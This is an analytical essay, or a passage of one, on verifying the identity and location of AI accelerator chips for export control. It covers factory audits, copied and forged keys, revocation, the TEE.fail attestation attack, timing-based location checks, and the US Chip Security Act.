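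Delay might be a bigger worry than cost. A maker that is short of accelerators won't want a new test line to stand idle until auditors can come. The GSMA offers provisional certification, which a site can get once its systems and procedures are in place but before live production starts, and auditors return later to watch live production. Accelerator plants could be certified the same way, though a plant that fails the later audit will already have shipped chips.

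Getting auditors into some countries is harder. The SIM scheme has done this better than one might expect, with 17 of the 67 sites on its April 2024 list in mainland China. But six of those 17, and eleven sites elsewhere, were accredited on the basis of a remote audit or a temporary extension. A remote audit depends heavily on where the site's staff point the camera. An extension can keep a certificate valid for months after its normal expiry, as GSMA's *SAS UP Temp Extension Certificate Ardentec Singapore* (2024) did for a chip-testing company from July 2024 to January 2025.

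Chinese SIM makers let foreign auditors in because they want to sell to foreign phone companies. A company that makes accelerators only for its home market has no such reason, and its government may see the auditors as spies. Accreditation therefore looks much more promising for accelerators meant for export than for a country's own undeclared supply.

Auditors see only a few days out of two years, so staff can follow the rules during the visit and go back to shortcuts afterwards. This is the hardest objection to answer. The certificates record only that the site met the requirements during the audit and showed "an ability and intent" to keep meeting them, and the GSMA and its auditors accept no liability if the site fails.

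Auditors on a short visit can use records to check a longer period, if they check enough of them. Suppose a plant ran 1,000 batches in the past year and someone tampered with 10. Auditors who trace 20 batches at random have about an 18% chance of picking a bad one. If they trace 200, the chance rises to about 89%. Software could check the plant's counts of chips and certificates for every batch against the foundry's and the CA's records, which a dishonest plant manager can't easily change. But the SAS-UP standard expects a site to keep a batch's production history available for only up to 12 months, so auditors who return after two years may find that the first year's records are gone. An accelerator can stay in service for much longer than 12 months, so a scheme for accelerators should probably require the plant to keep its records for the life of the chip.

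Someone would also have to penalise plants that fail. In the SIM industry, the phone companies that lose money from clones belong to the association that sets the rules, and their servers trust a shared root. Accelerator makers such as NVIDIA run their own roots. NVIDIA could refuse to give a CA certificate to any site without accreditation, but it would be enforcing the rule against its own production lines during a shortage. Large cloud companies could require accreditation in their purchase contracts, and governments could make it a condition of an export licence. Either could start by requiring the maker to name the site that signed each certificate, so that buyers can check whether that site is accredited.

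## What a valid identity proves, and what can be repaired after delivery

Years after an accelerator leaves the factory, a verifier may send it a challenge and get back a signature, a certificate that names chip 17, and a report on its firmware. The verifier wants to conclude that chip 17 is a genuine accelerator of a certain model and is in the rack where its owner says it is. Getting from the signature to that conclusion takes several steps, any of which can fail.

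### From a good signature to the machine in the rack

| Step in the argument | What would break it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The signature and certificate are valid | A false root certificate, a replayed answer or a revoked certificate | The verifier's own copy of the root, a fresh challenge, a current revocation list |
| So something that can use the private key has just answered | A way to forge signatures without the key | Years of failed public attempts to break the signature scheme |
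| Only one device can use that key | Extraction, or a copy made in the factory | A secret made on the chip, audited records, a search for duplicates |
| That device is a genuine chip | A forged certificate | Authenticated signing requests, production records |
| The chip is the model on the certificate | A false entry by the certificate authority (CA) | Test records, a timed calculation |
| The chip is the hardware in question | A relayed answer, or substitution | Reply times, physical inspection |

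The verifier can settle the first two steps by checking the signature, but the rest depend on the chip's history and location.

A timed calculation can partly test whether a device is the model named in its certificate. It can expose a laptop that claims to be an accelerator, or a slow accelerator with a fast one's certificate. But if the CA has certified a fast, restricted accelerator as a slow, permitted one, the owner can pass the test by running it slowly.

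The final step can fail even if nobody has copied or forged anything. An empty server in Malaysia could relay each challenge over the internet to the real chip 17 in China and return the answer. The verifier would be right that the challenge is fresh, the chip is genuine and only one device has the key, but wrong about where the chip is.

If a verifier is 99% sure of each of the last four steps, and failures in them are unrelated, it can be about 96% sure of the conclusion. In practice the failures are often related. A vendor that secretly works for its government could copy keys, forge certificates and misstate models all at once.

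### Many devices with one name

Suppose someone copies chip 17's key into nineteen other devices, so that all twenty share it, each in a different company's data centre. Every customer who checks one of them sees a valid chip 17. Someone would have to compare results from different data centres to discover the copies.

Verifiers can show that two devices hold the same key by timing their answers to challenges sent from distant places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that returns within two milliseconds must come from within about 200 kilometres. If verifiers in Frankfurt and Singapore both get answers that fast at the same moment, two separate devices have the key. Without the time limit, one chip could answer both challenges over a network. If the answers came on different days, the owner could have moved the chip in between.

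A verifier finds copies of a key sooner by querying more machines at once. Suppose twenty devices share a key and the verifier queries a random 5% of all machines at the same moment each day. The chance of querying at least two of the twenty together is 26% on any given day and 95% within ten days. If only two devices share the key, the chance of querying both together is about 60% within a year. Since a signature takes so little work, the verifier may as well query every online machine.

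The maker's own attestation service is a natural place to look for duplicate keys. NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence service collects signed evidence from customers' GPUs, daily or on demand, and sends it to the company for checking. NVIDIA could therefore notice if the same key was being used in two places, although its description of the service doesn't mention a search for duplicates.

A search for duplicate identities works against someone who wants many devices accepted, but not against a smuggler who sells a chip abroad and keeps a copy of its key on a laptop. No duplicate appears because only the laptop ever answers queries.

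### Many names from one signing key

Suppose an employee with access to the CA's signing key uses it to certify 500 keys that he made himself. Every key has a different name, so the search for duplicate names that exposes twenty copies of chip 17 misses these forgeries. To find them remotely, somebody has to compare the certificates with records of what the factory built.

An outsider can compare only totals, and 500 forgeries could easily fit within his margin of error. The maker can do much better because it can compare the records key by key:

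| Key | Certificate | Final-test record | What happened to the chip | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Yes | Passed | Shipped | Nothing wrong |
| K2 | Yes | Passed, failed later | Crushed | Nothing wrong, but the maker should revoke the certificate |
| K3 | Yes | None | No record | Forgery |
| K4 | Yes | Passed | No record | Stolen or lost chip |
| K5 | No | Passed | Shipped | Failed or skipped certification |

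A forger who can edit the test records can make K3 look like K1, so it helps if the test house, the CA and the shipping department keep separate records. Buyers can add a check that nobody in the factory controls by reporting the public keys of the chips they receive. If a certified key is neither in the maker's warehouse nor on any buyer's list, the maker has reason to investigate.

The maker can do this years later if it has kept the records, and can then revoke only the suspicious certificates. The same comparison can expose surplus chips from a foundry that lied about its yield, but only if the maker counts dies as well as certificates.

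Physical inspection can find laptops falsely declared as accelerators, and it doesn't require factory records. The inspector picks a machine at random, disconnects it from the network so that it can't relay his challenge, and connects his own computer to it. If 2,000 of an owner's 10,000 declared accelerators are laptops, checking 20 machines gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 100 are laptops, checking 20 gives an 18% chance, and the inspector would have to check about 300 to reach 95%. He would still not notice a surplus chip with a genuine certificate, because it is a real accelerator.

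### The limits of revocation

When a maker learns that someone has copied chip 17's key, it can revoke the key's certificate. Verifiers who check the maker's revocation list will then reject every device that uses the key, including the real chip 17. The maker can't issue a new certificate for the same key, because the thief has that key too. If the chip derives its key from a seed burned into fuses, the maker can't change the key either. In that case, chip 17 still computes as well as before but can no longer prove its identity.

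An owner who discovers a leak therefore has a reason not to report it. A verifier who downloads the revocation list once a week may also keep accepting the copies for several days. Revocation has no effect on a smuggled accelerator whose user never needs to pass attestation.

### Randomness that the owner adds

Caliptra offers a partial repair. After delivery, the owner can burn extra random bits, called field entropy, into fuses set aside for them. If *s* is the device secret and *e* the field entropy, the chip computes a second secret

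*s*₂ = KDF(*s*, *e*)

where KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. It makes a second key pair from *s*₂, and certifies the new public key with the identity key. Someone who copied *s* in the factory doesn't know *e*, so he can't compute the second key.

CHIPS Alliance presents renewable identities as an advantage when a chip changes hands, because the new owner isn't stuck with the previous owner's identity. The protection depends on four assumptions:

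1. The thief copied *s* before the owner added *e*, and never gets to read the fuses again.
2. Nobody else knows *e*. The owner needs a sound source of random numbers and a computer that doesn't leak them.
3. The owner records the second public key from the real chip. A thief with *s* can invent his own *e*, derive a key from it and certify that key with the copied identity key, so a valid chain of certificates isn't enough. The owner has to read the key directly from a chip in his own building.
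4. From then on, the owner's verifiers accept only the keys he recorded. If they also accept any chain that leads back to the manufacturer, the thief's invented key will pass.

A cloud company that buys chips from a supplier it doesn't fully trust can meet these conditions fairly well, because it controls the building, the computer that makes *e* and the software that checks the keys.

A regulator who distrusts the owner gets almost none of this protection. The owner knows *e* because he chose it. If he also has *s*, either because the supplier gave him a copy or he found a way to read it, he can compute the second key on a laptop. He also decides which keys go on the list. The regulator could try to take over the owner's part by having the chip generate *e* itself under supervision and recording the resulting key in an official register. That would stop anyone who had only an old copy of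 *s* from computing the key. But the owner would then have the chip to himself for years, and he is the person best placed to read the fuses again.

### Keys taken from servers in use

In October 2025 researchers disclosed that they had extracted attestation keys from server processors without help from anyone in a factory. The processors were CPUs, not accelerators. These CPUs offer confidential computing, which means they run a customer's program in a protected area and sign reports about it with a certified key.

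In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they observed the traffic between a processor and its memory modules with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They recovered a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign reports for unprotected programs. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside the protected area on AMD's newest server processors.

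Chuang and colleagues then passed NVIDIA's attestation without needing a GPU's key. They presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran work outside any protected area. The GPU's identity was genuine, but the customer's data wasn't being sent to protected hardware.

This worked because a GPU's protection depends on the CPU beside it. NVIDIA says its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU, and Intel describes a protected GPU as an extension of a protected CPU. If the CPU's report is false, the customer has no trustworthy evidence that the GPU in the report is the one doing the work. Gu and colleagues had also concluded from the system's design that anyone who compromises the protected software on the CPU effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

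The same equipment probably wouldn't work on the GPU itself. The GPU's memory sits inside the package, so someone would have to open the package to put a device between the memory and the processor.

The vendors did not promise a fix. Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), says its protections don't cover physical attacks of this type. Intel also indicated to the researchers that it can't change how current processors encrypt memory through an update. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. AMD had already declined to fix a different physical attack for that reason, as its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* explains.

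This position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre's staff. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use these processors to avoid trusting the operator. Some of those applications now check that a server is in a known cloud facility, or accept only listed CPUs known to be in secure places.

Those remedies make it circular to use attestation to locate a chip. If a verifier can believe attestation only when the chip is in a building he already trusts, it can't be his main evidence of which building the chip is in. He needs other evidence, such as a visit or a measurement of how long the chip takes to reply.

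### Registers, location checks and licences

In a location check based on timing, an owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but he can't make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. If an answer signed with chip 17's key reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within a millisecond, something that can use the key is within about 100 kilometres of the server. The relay from Malaysia to China fails this test, but a laptop in Malaysia with a copy of the key passes it, wherever the chip is.

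The method is also fairly coarse. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles of fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, and every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the radius within which the chip might be. The method can usually show which country a chip is in, but not whether it is in a data centre or a warehouse across the road.

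In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some check of this kind. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

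The Act leaves the method open. Commerce could choose site inspections, written declarations by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It could therefore carry out the Act without using a chip's identity key. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year to act and lists "periodic" audits as one option. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Choosing machines at random also lets auditors learn something about 10,000 machines from a sample of 20.

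In December 2025, NVIDIA described its monitoring software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service, now called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will keep sending people to check customers' sites after shipment. The aim is to verify the identity and location of products for US export audits. NVIDIA gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties.

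How much these audits can prove depends on the GPU's generation. Fleet Intelligence covers Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but according to NVIDIA it attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For an H100, the inventory seems to depend on what a program on the owner's server reports, which is little better than a readable serial number. NVIDIA says the service groups machines by the location where the customer enrolled them, but doesn't explain how the service would measure location independently.

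Rules that stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence would go further than registers or location checks. Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted such rules. The Chip Security Act doesn't go that far. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and left more invasive measures to a later study.

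If accelerators ever need a licence to run, in the form of a signed permit for each chip's own public key, copied keys will matter more than they do for a register, and forged certificates will matter less. Twenty accelerators with the same key could all run on one permit. A laptop holding a key with a forged certificate could pass as an accelerator in a register. It could also get a permit, but the permit would be useless unless the owner could load that key into an actual accelerator.

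### Ordinary smugglers and hostile states

Supporters of the Act think existing chips are good enough for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that little needs to change because working prototypes of location verification already run on H100s and accelerators already transmit plenty of data about themselves. Foster took a similar view in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), discussing the use of cryptographic challenges and technology already in the chips. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this.

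For ordinary smuggling, the supporters' case seems strong. The dummy servers in the Supermicro indictment allegedly fooled inspectors with stickers, but a dummy can't sign a challenge. A smuggler could relay the challenge to the real chip, but the reply time would expose the relay. If he said the chip had broken, the inspector could ask to see it. He could also extract the key, but a laboratory method that destroys the chip would leave him with nothing to sell. He needs a method that copies the key, leaves the chip working, and can be repeated on every chip he sells. Nobody has publicly shown this on an accelerator. Even if he could defeat the check with enough effort, doing so may cost more than the smuggling earns.

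Others doubt the technology is ready even for that. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, calls the Act "not currently a viable solution" and expects it to do more harm than good.

The security documents themselves provide the most direct argument against relying on chip identities to check up on a state. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks like the one in 2025, and the threat models for Caliptra and NVIDIA's confidential computing have similar exclusions. A government that runs its own data centres is the kind of attacker these documents leave out, because it has the chips, the laboratories and as much time as it needs. If it can order a vendor to supply keys or certificates, it doesn't need the laboratories.

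A government can also forbid its data centres to run the verification software, in which case an outside verifier gets no signatures from them. China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned NVIDIA for questioning over concerns about its verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware.
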